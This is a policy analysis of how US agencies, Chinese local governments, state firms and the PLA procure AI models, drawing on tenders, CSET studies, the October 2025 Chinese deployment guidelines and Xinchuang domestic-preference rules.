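The most obvious reason is that users form habits. According to FedScoop, the procurement scholar Tillipman said in a George Mason University webinar that most people stay with the product they know because "it's just such a pain to migrate". She doubts that the deals technically lock agencies into one product, but thinks that staff come to depend on the tools, which weakens the agencies' bargaining power. Federal procurement rules include a warning about suppliers that enter with prices below cost. Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026)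 claims that use across federal civilian agencies grew roughly 20-fold in a year. Growth of that size at a price near zero shows that staff wanted the product, but not yet that agencies will pay for it.

A cheap trial also lets the developer see how the customer uses the product. Greg Barbaccia, then the federal chief information officer, told FedScoop in December 2025 that he expected suppliers to base their renewal prices on usage during the trial. Usage data could help both sides, since agencies would also learn what they were using and what it cost to run. Permission to train models on government documents would be a separate and much more valuable concession.

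Developers also make $1 offers to help them get security authorization. Demand from major agencies could qualify a company for FedRAMP's fast track, and a $1 offer makes that demand much easier to show. GSA's agreement with xAI included a path to versions of Grok that meet FedRAMP and Pentagon security standards. Once one agency has approved a product, others can reuse much of the work, so the cost of the first approval is partly an investment in later sales.

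Developers may also value their standing with officials and other customers, though this is harder to measure. The new OpenAI and Anthropic agreements extend the discounts to state, local and tribal governments. OpenAI says about 23 million people could get access, several times the size of the federal workforce.

Before the trials ended, Tillipman warned that agencies' leverage "will not survive renewal". The outcome partly supports her, since OpenAI and Anthropic replaced nominal prices with charges that grow with use and could become expensive. But GSA obtained large discounts without promising to buy anything, and Google's continued $0.47 offer gives agencies a cheap alternative. Competition among developers seems to have preserved some of the government's bargaining power. A better test of her warning will come in late 2028 and early 2029, when the discounts on ChatGPT and Claude expire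 and agencies will have had several years to build their work around these products.

### Control over access

The government controls who may sell to it even when the price is near zero. An agency decides which chatbots its staff may use at work, and a developer that wants to sell through OneGov must accept GSA's terms. OpenAI's 2026 agreement, for instance, includes GSA's conditions on protecting government data. An agency that cancels a $1 contract saves almost nothing, but the developer may lose thousands of users and its chance at later revenue.

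A product can meet the Pentagon's technical standard and still need the department's permission. The Pentagon kept Claude off GenAI.mil, a site open to 3 million people, for reasons unrelated to price or a lack of security authorization. GenAI.mil operates at Impact Level 5, and Amazon's government cloud offers some Claude models authorized for Impact Levels 4 and 5, according to MeriTalk.

However, the government does not fully control which AI tools its agencies and staff use. Agencies can also reach Claude through Amazon's and Google's clouds, so removing Anthropic from GSA's catalogue would not by itself cut them off. In a 2026 Thomson Reuters study that FedScoop cites, 27 percent of government professionals reported using AI tools that their organisation had not approved.

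## How did domestic models spread through China's government and state firms, and on what terms?

Chinese government offices and state-owned enterprises mostly arranged their own chatbots project by project, whereas American agencies could order one from a single catalogue for about a dollar. State firms were prominent among the buyers in 2024, and local governments followed in early 2025, after DeepSeek released a strong model that anyone could download for free. The central government did not issue guidelines for government use until October 2025. They cover what offices should use AI models for and how, but let each buyer choose among the models that developers have registered with the regulator.

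### Tenders from 2024 to 2026

In the first half of 2024, companies won 81 Chinese tenders involving large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots. A year earlier there had been one, according to Jiang (2024) in *China's public sector accelerates AI adoption in 2024*. The number rose from 23 in the first quarter to 58 in the second. The winners included Zhipu, iFlytek (a company best known for speech recognition), Baidu, Huawei and Tencent.

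The main customers were in energy (19 deals), telecoms (14), finance (12) and scientific research (10), rather than in government offices. Those four fields made up two-thirds of the total. State-owned enterprises dominate energy, telecoms and finance. The Nuclear Power Institute of China, for example, wanted Zhipu's models to help staff find information in material it had built up over years. One of the government buyers, a district environmental agency in Beijing, bought models to help predict flood seasons.

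The count covers contracts that used the word *damoxing* ("large model") on two official tender websites. It misses purchases under other names and those that state firms made without a public tender, and it may include projects in which the model was a minor part. It does not include contract values.

The market-research company IDC estimates that Chinese buyers, including private customers, spent RMB 3.07 billion (about $430 million) in the first half of 2025 on projects in which a supplier adapts and installs a model, according to Huanqiu's *IDC: Large-Model Market Takes Off*. That was 122 percent more than a year earlier. They spent another RMB 1.29 billion on cloud access to models. IDC found that the buyers of installed models were mainly in finance, government, energy, utilities and healthcare, along with state-owned enterprises.

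Baidu's cloud business held 16.6 percent of the market for installed models, or roughly RMB 510 million. It built models for the electricity company State Grid and the data centre of the Ministry of Emergency Management. The same article says Baidu has customers at more than 65 percent of centrally owned enterprises. But the article reads like company publicity, and some of these customers may rent Baidu's servers without using its models.

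Individual purchases from 2026 give an idea of the sums involved:

- A subsidiary of Digital China Holdings, an IT services group, won the first part of a project worth more than RMB 10 million to build a public AI platform for the city of Changchun, according to Zhitong Finance (2026).
- The Shanghai district of Minhang budgeted RMB 18.5 million for a platform that would run models for its offices.
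- For one lot of a project to run AI models for Beijing's city government, a cloud company bid RMB 27.5 million.
- The Shanghai Municipal Educational Examinations Authority (2026) set aside RMB 1 million for a data platform and research on a specialised exam model. It negotiated with a single supplier instead of holding a competition.

These four are not a representative sample. The largest is worth almost $4 million, about twice what the Pentagon has recorded for any one of its four AI awards of 2025. But the seller in Changchun and the bidder in Beijing make their money from installing systems or renting out computers, and neither is the developer of a leading model.

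### The DeepSeek rollout

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that cities could run on their own computers. Hardware companies also sold "all-in-one machines", servers that come with a model and the necessary software. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology's *Research Report on Large-Model All-in-One Machines* (2025) lists government first among the sectors that use them and attributes their appeal to quick installation, ease of use and control over data.

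The Chinese think tank Zhiding counted 72 provincial and city governments that had "fully deployed" DeepSeek by early March, according to China Brief's *PRC Deploys DeepSeek Across Local Governments*. China has a little over 360 governments at the provincial and prefecture levels, so that is at most about a fifth of them.

Cities used the model in different ways. Guiyang, the capital of Guizhou province, introduced a chatbot for questions about city services, added AI to its 12345 complaints hotline, and used it to help dispatch emergency services. Shenzhen trained officials to use DeepSeek and assured residents that a professional team would remain available around the clock. Beijing launched an assistant that helps businesses register and fill in forms, and promoted it as an "AI civil servant".

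Some of this was political signalling. In March 2025 the government's annual work report mentioned large AI models for the first time and called for their "extensive application". Beijing's city government began using DeepSeek on 4 March, the day the annual political meetings opened there. Officials could show enthusiasm for national policy quickly and cheaply by adopting a free model. Zhiding's count does not measure how many people used the resulting systems.

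Some announcements also exaggerated what DeepSeek contributed. Within three weeks of R1's release, the state-controlled operator of Ningbo Zhoushan Port reported that it was using the model at the port's gates to recognise cargo, vehicles and customs seals. R1 processes only text, so another system must have done the recognising.

Real use is most plausible where a city added the model to a service that people already relied on. Staff on Guiyang's hotline, for example, have an obvious reason to want help sorting the complaints and enquiries it receives. A Guiyang official also claimed that DeepSeek could save lives by recommending first aid to people who call for help. China Brief reports no evidence for this claim and gives no user numbers for the three cities.

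The Chinese government helps pay for access to models that are already cheap, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission. These subsidies make demand harder to interpret, because some users might stop using the models if they had to pay the full price.

### One district's plan, step by step

Few announcements explain how a local government uses a model. Minhang District Big Data Centre's *Minhang Large-Model Application Support Platform* (2026), the tender for the Shanghai project, does so in detail. It shows what the district ordered in February 2026 but doesn't show what the winning bidder delivered.

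The first step is the hardware. Minhang wanted five AI servers, each with at least eight domestic accelerator chips, plus other servers for applications and storage. Each chip needed at least 96 gigabytes of memory, so each AI server would have at least 768 gigabytes. The full version of R1 has 671 billion parameters and needs about 671 gigabytes if each parameter takes up one byte, so one copy would fill most of the memory in a server that met the minimum.

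Bidders could earn 12 of the 100 points by proving that their chips and management software worked with five named models: two versions of DeepSeek R1, two of Baidu's ERNIE models and one of Alibaba's Qwen models. All five had come out by mid-2025, so they were already more than half a year old. The software also had to let the district import other models later, which would make it easier to replace a developer.

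The winning integrator had to install everything, provide a team of at least 25 people, deliver the AI servers within seven days of the first payment, and finish the platform within six months. It also had to train officials and keep maintenance staff on site for a year. Price counted for 10 points in the bid scoring, fewer than the 15 for the team. The district would pay in five instalments, with the last 30 percent due after a trial period and final inspection.

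Officials would get nine tools. Seven of them handle internal paperwork:

- drafting official documents
- formatting documents
- proofreading
- writing minutes
- writing notices of meetings
- answering questions about internal rules
- comparing lists of official duties

The other two would answer questions about local culture and about policies that benefit businesses. The platform only had to support 100 users online at once, with 30 making requests simultaneously. That is very little for the government of a district with more than two million residents, which suggests a trial or a service for occasional use.

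Data from the platform would belong to the government, and the supplier could not use it for any other purpose. The district would also own any software written specially for the project. Facial-recognition companies seem to have built commercial products on police footage. If the district enforces these terms, a supplier could not do the same with the government's data.

### Shortages and idle computers

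Computing power is the main cost of such a project when the models are free. In Shouxinyun Technology's *Itemised Bid Price List* (2026) for the Beijing project, memory and processing on AI chips make up 96 percent of the RMB 27.5 million price. The rest covers ordinary servers, software and security. The list includes no charge for a model, though the city may pay for models under another lot. Over eight months, the company would supply as much chip memory as about 63 of Minhang's AI servers have.

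A China Brief article reports that a lack of computing power and energy in many parts of the country hinders the use of AI in public services, yet many of China's new data centres stand unused. Companies, including a textile manufacturer and an MSG producer, announced more than 500 data centres in 2023 and 2024. Luong notes that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia offered to cut cloud providers' electricity bills by up to half, but that data centres there used only 20 to 30 percent of their capacity.

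China's total computing capacity is not the problem. The country had 1.59 million petaflops of AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, the second most in the world, according to a Xinhua report cited in *Cyber Industry Weekly* (2026), a publication of the National Engineering Research Center for Industrial Control System Information Security. (A petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second.) The Beijing bid offered 213 petaflops, about 1/7,500 of the national total if the two figures use the same measure.

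Spare computing capacity is of limited use to a city office if it's in the wrong place, because officials can't send confidential documents to just any data centre and a hotline model has to respond quickly. If every office buys its own servers to avoid these problems, many of those servers will probably sit idle outside busy periods.

Sharing a cloud is cheaper for departments than building their own. Beijing Big Data Centre's *Procurement Requirements* (2026) states that city departments should in principle stop building their own clouds and move existing ones to the city's. *Itemised Price List* (2026), part of a bid for some of that shared cloud, puts the rent for five machines with eight AI chips each, 40 in total, at RMB 1.6 million a year. Minhang's plan also included 40 chips and had a much higher budget, but it specified more memory per chip and the budget also covered storage and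 software.

### The October 2025 guidelines

On 10 October 2025 the central government responded to the rush with the *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025). The guidelines come from the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, and the NDRC, the planning body that also oversees the bidding law. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has published an English translation.

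The guidelines suggest 13 uses in four groups:

- **Public services:** answering questions, helping with applications, and matching people and companies to policies that benefit them.
- **Social governance:** monitoring infrastructure with cameras and drones, assisting law enforcement, and predicting market risks.
- **Office work:** drafting documents, finding information, and assigning tasks.
- **Decision support:** warning of disasters, planning emergency responses, assessing policies, and reviewing projects.

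Some of these uses carry far greater risks than others, since a false lead given to police could harm an innocent person, while a poorly drafted meeting notice wastes an official's time. The guidelines partly reflect this difference. For common tasks such as drafting, offices should use only models that are proven in the market and that their developers have filed with the regulator. For specialised work such as law enforcement, departments may train models on their own data and expertise.

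To prevent duplication, provinces are supposed to set up shared platforms with computing power and models for the offices below them. Prefectures follow their province's requirements, and counties and lower levels should in principle use what the higher government provides rather than build their own. The guidelines also propose that companies build and run the systems while governments pay according to use.

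Secrecy rules apply from a model's selection to its retirement. Officials must keep state secrets, internal work secrets and other sensitive information out of unclassified models. Departments must also guard against leaks that arise when a model combines pieces of information that are harmless on their own. The use of AI in classified systems is to proceed "steadily", under the national secrecy authority.

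Under the guidelines, models may only assist officials. When a tool serves the public or businesses, departments must label its output, warn users of the model's limits, and review the output, for example by having a person check it or by comparing answers from several models. These are sensible precautions against invented answers, but comparing models is a weaker check than human review because models trained on similar material can make the same mistake. The guidelines set no penalty for an official who approves a wrong answer, though other laws may.

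The security provisions require departments to test models before launch, defend them against malicious prompts, keep and audit logs, and report incidents. These duties fall mainly on the office that runs the model rather than its developer.

The guidelines warn against show projects in unusually blunt terms. Under the heading "digital formalism", they tell departments not to chase the latest technology for its own sake, build redundant systems, abandon systems after building them, or force staff to use them. The list suggests that central officials considered these problems common enough to mention, though it doesn't show how much money offices wasted.

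CSET's translators note that the guidelines neither explain how to choose a model nor recommend any. The filing requirement limits the choice of models for common tasks, but an office still has to compare the filed models itself. The guidelines provide no scoring rules or standard contract, although Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration adopted guidelines for deployment and application of large-scale AI models* classes them as public procurement policy.

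### Filing and content rules

The filing requirement comes from China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which have applied since August 2023 to chatbots and similar services that companies offer to the public. Providers must use lawful training data and keep output in line with "core socialist values", which rules out, for instance, calls to overthrow the government. Before launching a service that could influence public opinion, a company must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities.

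In the first phase of a 2026 campaign to enforce these rules, the Cyberspace Administration acted against more than 14,000 AI products and removed over six million pieces of illegal content, according to Merits & Tree's *AI Monthly* (2026), a law firm's newsletter. A developer that ignored the rules would risk its whole consumer business in China, which gives it a much stronger reason to comply than a few city contracts do.

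Purchasing extends the rules slightly. The Interim Measures exempt organisations that use generative AI internally without offering it to the public, but under the guidelines even an internal drafting tool should run on a filed model. This adds almost no burden for a developer that already sells to the public, because it has to file anyway. It matters more to a company that sells only to businesses, and it could exclude foreign models that nobody has filed.

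One buyer, Minhang district, cited the Interim Measures as background in its tender but did not ask for proof of filing in its scoring rules or technical requirements. Instead, it ordered a filter for everything users type and everything the model writes. The filter had to recognise more than 40 types of risk, including separate categories for political attacks and for content about Xi Jinping. It could then let the text through, replace it with a standard reply or block it. A separate service, rather than the model, would answer questions on subjects such as national leaders, sovereignty and ethnic conflict.

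Minhang also wanted software to test models against the five risk categories of China's cybersecurity standards committee and against attempts to trick them. An office that downloads an open-weight model doesn't get the filters the developer runs on its own website, which is probably why Minhang had to buy them. The cost of meeting the content rules therefore falls on the integrator and the buyer. One tender cannot show how often other offices demand a filing certificate.

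### Who sets the terms?

Central regulators decide which models developers may offer to the public, and central policy gives domestic products an advantage. The provinces are supposed to decide which computers and models lower offices can use. But the office buying the system writes the tender, and the tender's scoring rules can matter more to a supplier than any national document. In Minhang, a bidder's certificates and past projects could earn more points than a low price.

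Central influence over these buyers is uneven. By their own wording, the guidelines are an "orientation" and a "basic reference", so an office that departs from them doesn't clearly break a rule. Minhang published its tender four months after they came out. Under the guidelines, county-level units should not build their own platforms, and China's official statistics class Shanghai's districts as county-level. But district governments in Shanghai rank higher than ordinary counties, so Minhang could argue that the restriction does not apply to it. Its tender also gives duplicated models and scattered computing power as reasons for building the platform, since offices across the district would share it.

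The guidelines have had a clearer effect on how suppliers present their products. Alibaba Cloud's *Digital Government 2.0* (2026), a presentation on the website of Fujian's industry department, repeats all 13 recommended uses in the same four groups. A developer that wants government customers can use the list as a guide to what officials will feel safe buying. Alibaba may not have changed its models to suit the list, since a general-purpose model can already do much of the office work.

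When thousands of buyers purchase separately, each has little power to demand changes from a developer. A district that spends RMB 18.5 million, most of it on hardware and installation, can't expect Alibaba to change how it trains Qwen. If the district downloads DeepSeek's model for free, it has no payments to withhold, and switching to another model may have little effect on DeepSeek.

Provincial platforms could change this. If provinces bought for all the offices below them, about 30 large customers would replace thousands of small ones, and each could demand better security or evidence of reliability. Paying by usage would make the threat of switching more serious, at least for developers that run the models themselves. But a province could also favour a local company and leave its offices with no alternative. The guidelines would cover only government departments, so the power companies,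 banks and telecoms operators that drew so much attention from suppliers in 2024 could go on setting their own terms.

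## What does the Chinese military buy, and from whom?

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) buys AI through thousands of mostly small projects. Most suppliers in its published contracts are private companies, but state-owned defence groups win most of the money. Some tenders name a model from DeepSeek or another developer, but the supplier is usually an integrator rather than the developer.

### What tender notices reveal

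Much of what outsiders know about these purchases comes from notices on the PLA's procurement website. A request describes what a military unit wants to buy, and an award notice names the winner and often the price. CSET, the Georgetown centre that translated China's 2025 guidelines, has published one study of awards and one of requests.

Both studies define "AI-related" broadly, to include drones, robots, virtual-reality training and data collection as well as language models. The award study, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), searched for Chinese keywords and had an OpenAI model assess each notice. A person decided the cases where the two methods disagreed.

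The notices leave out classified purchases. The second study, *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul 2026), uses requests that are no longer online and withholds references to individual documents because they are sensitive, so other researchers can't easily check its findings. The requests also don't show whether any company delivered a working product.

Public notices probably overstate the role of private companies. Probasco and colleagues think the PLA publishes such specific requests partly to attract suppliers from outside the traditional defence industry. They found no requests for major weapons systems, which the PLA has historically bought from state-owned groups.

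### The suppliers

McFaul and colleagues collected 2,857 award notices from January 2023 to December 2024. The 2,090 notices that gave a price totalled $535.5 million, averaging about $256,000 each. Of the 3,789 organisations that appeared as bidders, 1,560 won a contract. The researchers looked more closely at the 338 that won at least two, counting subsidiaries as part of their parent where the parent was known.

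Of those 338, 243 (72 percent) were "non-traditional vendors", which the study defines as companies that do not report any state ownership.

| Supplier type | Organisations | Contracts | Recorded value | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-traditional vendors | 243 | 764 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |
| State-owned enterprises | 40 | about 410 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Universities and research institutes | 55 | 423 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |

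The counts of state firms and their contracts follow from the study's other figures. State firms received about 63 percent of the recorded money and non-traditional vendors about 26 percent. These shares are approximate because more than a fifth of the contracts have no published price.

The leading state-owned supplier, China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, won 90 contracts. It makes military radars and software for drone swarms. The Chinese Academy of Sciences and its institutes won 92 contracts. iFlytek Digital, the most successful non-traditional vendor, won 20, including one for a speech-translation system and one for a decision-support system.

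iFlytek Digital also shows how loosely the label fits. It was a subsidiary of the speech-recognition company iFlytek until 2021, when iFlytek reportedly sold its shares to a group that consisted of iFlytek executives. iFlytek itself has links to the Chinese Academy of Sciences. McFaul and colleagues warn that many of the 243 vendors almost certainly have informal or hidden ties to the state.

The study found some signs of competition. Each type of supplier won between 61 and 63 percent of the contracts where it was listed as a bidder. But a notice lists only the three most competitive bids, so the data omits many losing bidders.

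The contracts are small, but winning one can lead to secret or invitation-only work with higher margins than civilian sales. Registered military suppliers may also receive subsidies and gain a better reputation. For a young company, these later benefits could easily be worth more than the first contract.

The PLA published 1,249 AI-related awards between May and December 2024, a fifth more than in the same months of 2023. None of the suppliers the study profiles is a leading developer of general-purpose models. However, the data ends just before DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, so it does not cover the tenders that followed.

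### From requirement to award

The CSET study of requests draws on more than 9,000 documents from the same two years. The PLA wanted software to track ships and submarines, combine data from different sensors, translate foreign broadcasts, predict social unrest and advise commanders. China's leaders seem to want machine advice partly because they distrust their officers' judgment. According to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*, which summarizes a later article by the same researchers, the PLA also hopes AI will make up for its limited combat experience.

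The two CSET studies don't pair requests with awards, so the steps below draw on different purchases.

1. **The unit states its requirement.** One request called for an "intelligent deepfake system". It would gather public video, audio, images and text in at least ten languages and store them in a searchable library. Users could then replace the faces of people in videos and generate synthetic scenes with voices.
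2. **Companies check whether they qualify.** Many requests require at least three years in business, and classified projects require a separate clearance.
3. **The unit chooses a supplier.** PIESAT, a listed company that specialises in satellites and remote sensing, won $572,622 for a "Big Data Analysis and Artificial Intelligence Application System". For some purchases the PLA names a single supplier without a competition.
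4. **The supplier delivers.** Many contracts allow only three to six months. The public record normally ends with the award, so outsiders rarely learn whether the system worked.

The three-year rule may help explain why integrators are so common. DeepSeek was founded in 2023 and could not have met the rule in either year of the study. But an older company could bid and supply DeepSeek's model, which some of the requests asked for.

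Small budgets and short deadlines suggest that the PLA is running many cheap experiments and expects some to fail. But an anonymous employee of a leading Chinese technology company, cited by Observatorio Global UDLAP, named long procurement cycles and the military's strict cost controls as major obstacles. Short deadlines and long procurement cycles can coexist if approval takes far longer than the work itself.

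A public notice may also come late in the process. In January 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University published a study on "kill webs", networks that would use AI to direct weapons during combat at sea. Six days later, the PLA announced that the university had won a contract to develop the idea, according to OODA Loop's *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI*. That is hardly enough time for a competition, so the PLA had presumably chosen the university before the study appeared.

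### Tenders that name a model

The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, published in October 2025, found dozens of procurement documents from the previous six months that explicitly called for DeepSeek-based tools. These are a tiny share of the PLA's purchasing, since the procurement website posts around 25,000 notices a day. Private companies won most of the contracts. The analysis suggests that they respond to new technology faster than state-owned enterprises, which tend to be more cautious.

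More recent examples come from an investigation by two committees of the US House of Representatives, which IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes:

- In October 2024 a notice asked for Zhipu's GLM models on a military office network, where the military could adapt them for its own use.
- In January 2026 the military sought servers for a command system that could run both DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen.
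- On 10 July 2026 a notice specified DeepSeek for a cyber range, a closed network on which staff practise attacks and defence. The model had to support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration".

The committees did not identify any live operation in which the military had used DeepSeek. The January request suggests that the PLA does not want to depend on one developer. If the same servers can run both DeepSeek and Qwen, the military can switch models without replacing the most expensive part of the system.

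Military researchers plan more ambitious uses than those in these tenders. Taipei Times (2025) reported that Beihang University, known for military aviation research, has filed a patent for a system that uses DeepSeek to help drone swarms decide how to deal with small drones and light aircraft. Experts at the National University of Defense Technology think DeepSeek could combine radar, satellite and drone data for electronic warfare. A patent or conference paper is weaker evidence of military use than a purchase, because its author may never build the system.

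Chinese specialists have doubts about DeepSeek's models too. Experts at a PLA artillery academy consider R1 too large for small autonomous vehicles. The Jamestown Foundation also cites worries that V3 sometimes gives unstable or risky advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively. Evaluations by defence institutes found that response times varied and results were hard to reproduce when the network was under strain. Some analysts fear that open models make it easier for an enemy to study and manipulate the system.

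### The 100 Trust case

Shanxi 100 Trust Information Technology is a private company with 266 employees in a coal-mining region of northern China. Its clearance for classified projects lets it compete with state-owned enterprises, and it won one of the largest contracts in the Jamestown analysis. Its defence contracts, worth tens of millions of renminbi, are all for AI hardware, mostly based on Huawei chips. Like the suppliers of civilian "all-in-one machines", 100 Trust seems to make most of its money from the computers rather than the AI models that run on them.

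On 8 February 2026 the procurement department of the PLA's Cyberspace Force announced that 100 Trust had submitted false documents in a bid. It banned the company from all military procurement for a year. The policy analyst Charles Sun mentions the case in *The Private Firms Powering China's Military AI Push* (2026), an article for The Diplomat that QOSHE reposted.

The PLA had considerable power over 100 Trust. A significant share of the company's revenue appears to come from defence work, and one department's ban applied to every branch of the armed forces. The ban also covered the company's legal representative and its bidding agent. That should make it harder for the same people to return under a new name, which Sun considers an easy way for small Chinese firms to escape American sanctions.

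Sun argues that the speed that helps private firms win contracts also tempts them to exaggerate what they can do. This is plausible, but one case can't establish it, and he says such violations are common in PLA procurement. He also concludes that private firms, rather than the state's defence industry, do most of the delivering. That fits the number of contracts in the CSET data but not their value, since state firms won contracts worth more than twice as much as those of non-traditional vendors.

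The ban on 100 Trust shows how the PLA punishes a bidder for fraud, but it gives little evidence of how the PLA would treat a company that objected to a military use of its product. The ban also had no obvious effect on DeepSeek, because another integrator could install the same model.

### Does DeepSeek support the military?

US officials have claimed that DeepSeek actively supports the Chinese military, and some governments cite such ties when they ban its products. The tenders show that the PLA wants DeepSeek's models, but not that the company helps supply them, because an integrator can install an open-weight model without the developer's involvement.

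Chinese military researchers have used outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train their own systems, according to a Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents, published by AsiaOne as *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). Few people would conclude from this that either company supports the PLA. The same caution should apply to DeepSeek, though a Chinese company would have more trouble refusing a request from its own military.

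Evidence of a direct relationship between DeepSeek and the military would include a signed contract, engineers sent by the company to adapt a model, or a special version trained on military data. Any of these could be secret, so their absence from public tenders doesn't rule out such a relationship.

The House committees reported signs of more direct contact with another developer, Zhipu. They said that people associated with a military cyber intelligence unit had visited its Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees had "moderate confidence" that the visits pointed to a channel between the unit and the company. According to IANS, their report did not say what the visitors discussed, so the visits could have concerned anything from a sales pitch to joint development.

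The PLA has much more influence over a developer that takes part in the procurement. The military can require an integrator to obtain a clearance, meet a deadline and deliver specified functions, and it can ban the integrator for cheating. As with civilian installations, it has no such power over a developer that has signed no contract and earns nothing from the deal. DeepSeek has little practical means of stopping the military from using a model it has already released, whereas a developer that keeps its model on its own servers can cut off a customer.

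## How far does China's Xinchuang programme reserve public demand for domestic AI?

Xinchuang, short for "information technology application innovation", steers the Chinese state towards domestic processors, operating systems and databases. Officials extended it to AI chips only in December 2025. None of its known lists covers AI models, so the programme affects model developers mainly through the chips their products have to run on.

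### From government offices to state companies

The programme grew out of Beijing's fears that foreign technology could expose the state to spying or that Washington could cut off the supply. It previously focused on replacing Intel and AMD processors and Oracle databases in government systems, according to Tom's Hardware. Chinese suppliers describe the order of coverage as "2+8+N", meaning the Communist Party and the government first, then eight sectors (finance, telecoms, electricity, oil, transport, aerospace, education and healthcare), then everyone else. The energy, telecoms and finance companies that led purchases of language models in 2024 all belong to these eight sectors.

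The best-known deadline for state-owned enterprises is 2027, but the public evidence for it is thin. In the Wall Street Journal article *China Intensifies Push to ‘Delete America’ From Its Technology*, Lin (2024) reported that a 2022 directive, Document 79, requires state companies in finance, energy and other sectors to replace the foreign software in their IT systems by 2027. People familiar with the matter told Lin that senior officials and executives could read the order but not copy it. State companies must also report their progress every quarter, according to Tom's Hardware's *China wants to rid itself of Western tech by 2027*, which relays the Journal's account without independently confirming it.

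A public version of Document 79 is titled *Notice on the Initiative to Launch Value Creation Benchmarking Against World-Class Enterprises* and comes from SASAC, the commission that supervises state-owned enterprises. CSET, which translated it, notes that this version encourages in-house innovation but doesn't mention removing foreign software. The deadline may be in an unpublished part, so outsiders can't check what exceptions the order allows or how many companies are on schedule. If Lin's description is right, a foreign AI model inside a state bank's systems would presumably count as foreign software, but no public text confirms or rules this out.

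### The security evaluation lists

Two state-backed centres, one specialising in information security and the other in protecting state secrets, assess products and publish a list of those that pass. Listed products gain access to critical sectors, according to *China Debuts First AI Chip Security List* (Li, 2026). The scheme traditionally covered computers, servers, operating systems, databases and similar products.

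On 26 May 2026 the centres added AI chips for the first time. Nine chips from seven Chinese companies passed, all at the same level, which DIGITIMES's *China clears 9 domestic AI chips for state procurement* (2026) calls Level I. Two are from Huawei, two from Alibaba, and one each from Biren, Hygon, Iluvatar CoreX, MetaX and Moore Threads. The certificates last three years.

The May list omitted Cambricon, one of China's leading designers of AI chips, and Kunlunxin, Baidu's chip unit. Companies can choose whether to submit products, according to an anonymous source cited by Tom's Hardware, so the omissions don't prove that their chips failed. In December 2025 Beijing had added AI processors from only Huawei and Cambricon to a separate Xinchuang procurement list. A buyer that consulted only the May list would therefore miss Cambricon, even though its processors are on the December list.

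### The 20 percent price advantage

The general price advantage for domestic goods in government procurement took effect on 1 January 2026. The State Council's *Notice on Implementing Domestic Product Standards and Related Policies in Government Procurement* (2025) confirms that evaluators deduct 20 percent from the domestic bidder's price when non-domestic products also compete. The buyer still pays the full price if that bidder wins. A domestic bid D therefore beats a non-domestic bid F on price when

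0.8 × D < F, or D < 1.25 × F.

A domestic supplier can thus charge almost 25 percent more and still rank first on price.

The notice defines a domestic product by up to three tests:

- Manufacturing, processing or assembly in China must turn materials or parts into a new product with a new name and use. Packaging, labelling and simple painting do not count.
- Components made in China must account for a minimum share of the product's component costs.
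- For certain products, key components must come from China or key production steps must take place there.

Only the first test applies until the finance ministry and its partners set the other requirements product by product. They have five years to do so, and each new requirement will have a transition period of three to five years. For now, a server assembled in China with American chips seems to qualify as domestic.

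Bidders have to show little for a product to count as domestic. In August 2026 Shouxinyun Technology, which bid to supply computing power to Beijing's city government, declared two models of AI server and a Huawei network switch to be domestic products. It gave the factories' names and addresses but left the component share blank, as the rules allow.

The advantage also applies to foreign companies that manufacture in China. Buyers may not discriminate by brand, owner or the nationality of investors, and goods made in China's bonded zones count as domestic under the finance and industry ministries' implementing opinion (2025). By contrast, every company on the AI chip list is Chinese.

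Projects that combine several products must meet a further condition. Shanghai's finance bureau and industry commission (2026) published the formula:

domestic goods ÷ (domestic goods + other goods + services) ≥ 80%

All the amounts are costs rather than prices. For goods, the relevant cost is the manufacturer's, and for services it is the bidder's.

Suppose a city office wants to buy AI servers and have them installed. Bidder A asks for RMB 12 million. Its costs are RMB 8.5 million for servers assembled in China, RMB 0.5 million for imported equipment and RMB 1 million for installation. Because the domestic share is 85 percent, the evaluators deduct 20 percent from the price and treat the bid as RMB 9.6 million. Bidder B offers imported servers for RMB 10 million and gets no deduction. A therefore ranks first on price, and if it wins, the office pays RMB 2 million more than B asked.

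Now suppose the office wants more custom work. A's price stays the same, but its costs are now RMB 7 million for domestic servers, 0.5 million for imported equipment and 2.5 million for services. The domestic share falls to 70 percent, so A loses the entire deduction and B ranks first. The rule may therefore disadvantage projects where an integrator does a lot of work to adapt a model, even if all its engineers are in China.

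Ranking first on price may not be worth much either. In Shanghai's Minhang district, price counted for 10 of 100 points. Chinese evaluators usually give the lowest bid full marks for price and the others a proportionate share. With that formula and the first set of costs, A would score 1.7 points less than B on price without the deduction and 0.4 points more with it. Minhang's 12 points for compatibility with named models could matter far more than the price advantage.

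### Chips, software and models

The table shows how the lists and the price advantage apply to each part of an AI purchase.

| Part | Security evaluation list | 20 percent advantage |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Yes, since May 2026 | Yes, usually as part of a server assembled in China |
| Operating systems and databases | Yes | Apparently not, if bought separately |
| AI models | No | Apparently not |

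The pressure to buy domestic products is strongest for chips, and it doesn't depend on the price advantage. Minhang required domestic AI chips, so a server with foreign chips could not compete even if it was cheaper.

Restrictions on foreign chips also extend to data centres outside government offices. In November 2025 Reuters reported, citing anonymous sources, that regulators had told new data centres with any state funding to use only domestic AI chips. Projects less than 30 percent complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, while officials would decide case by case on projects further along. Like the 2027 deadline, this order became known through press reports rather than a published rule. It could also affect private developers, since they may rent computing power in data centres subsidised by local governments.

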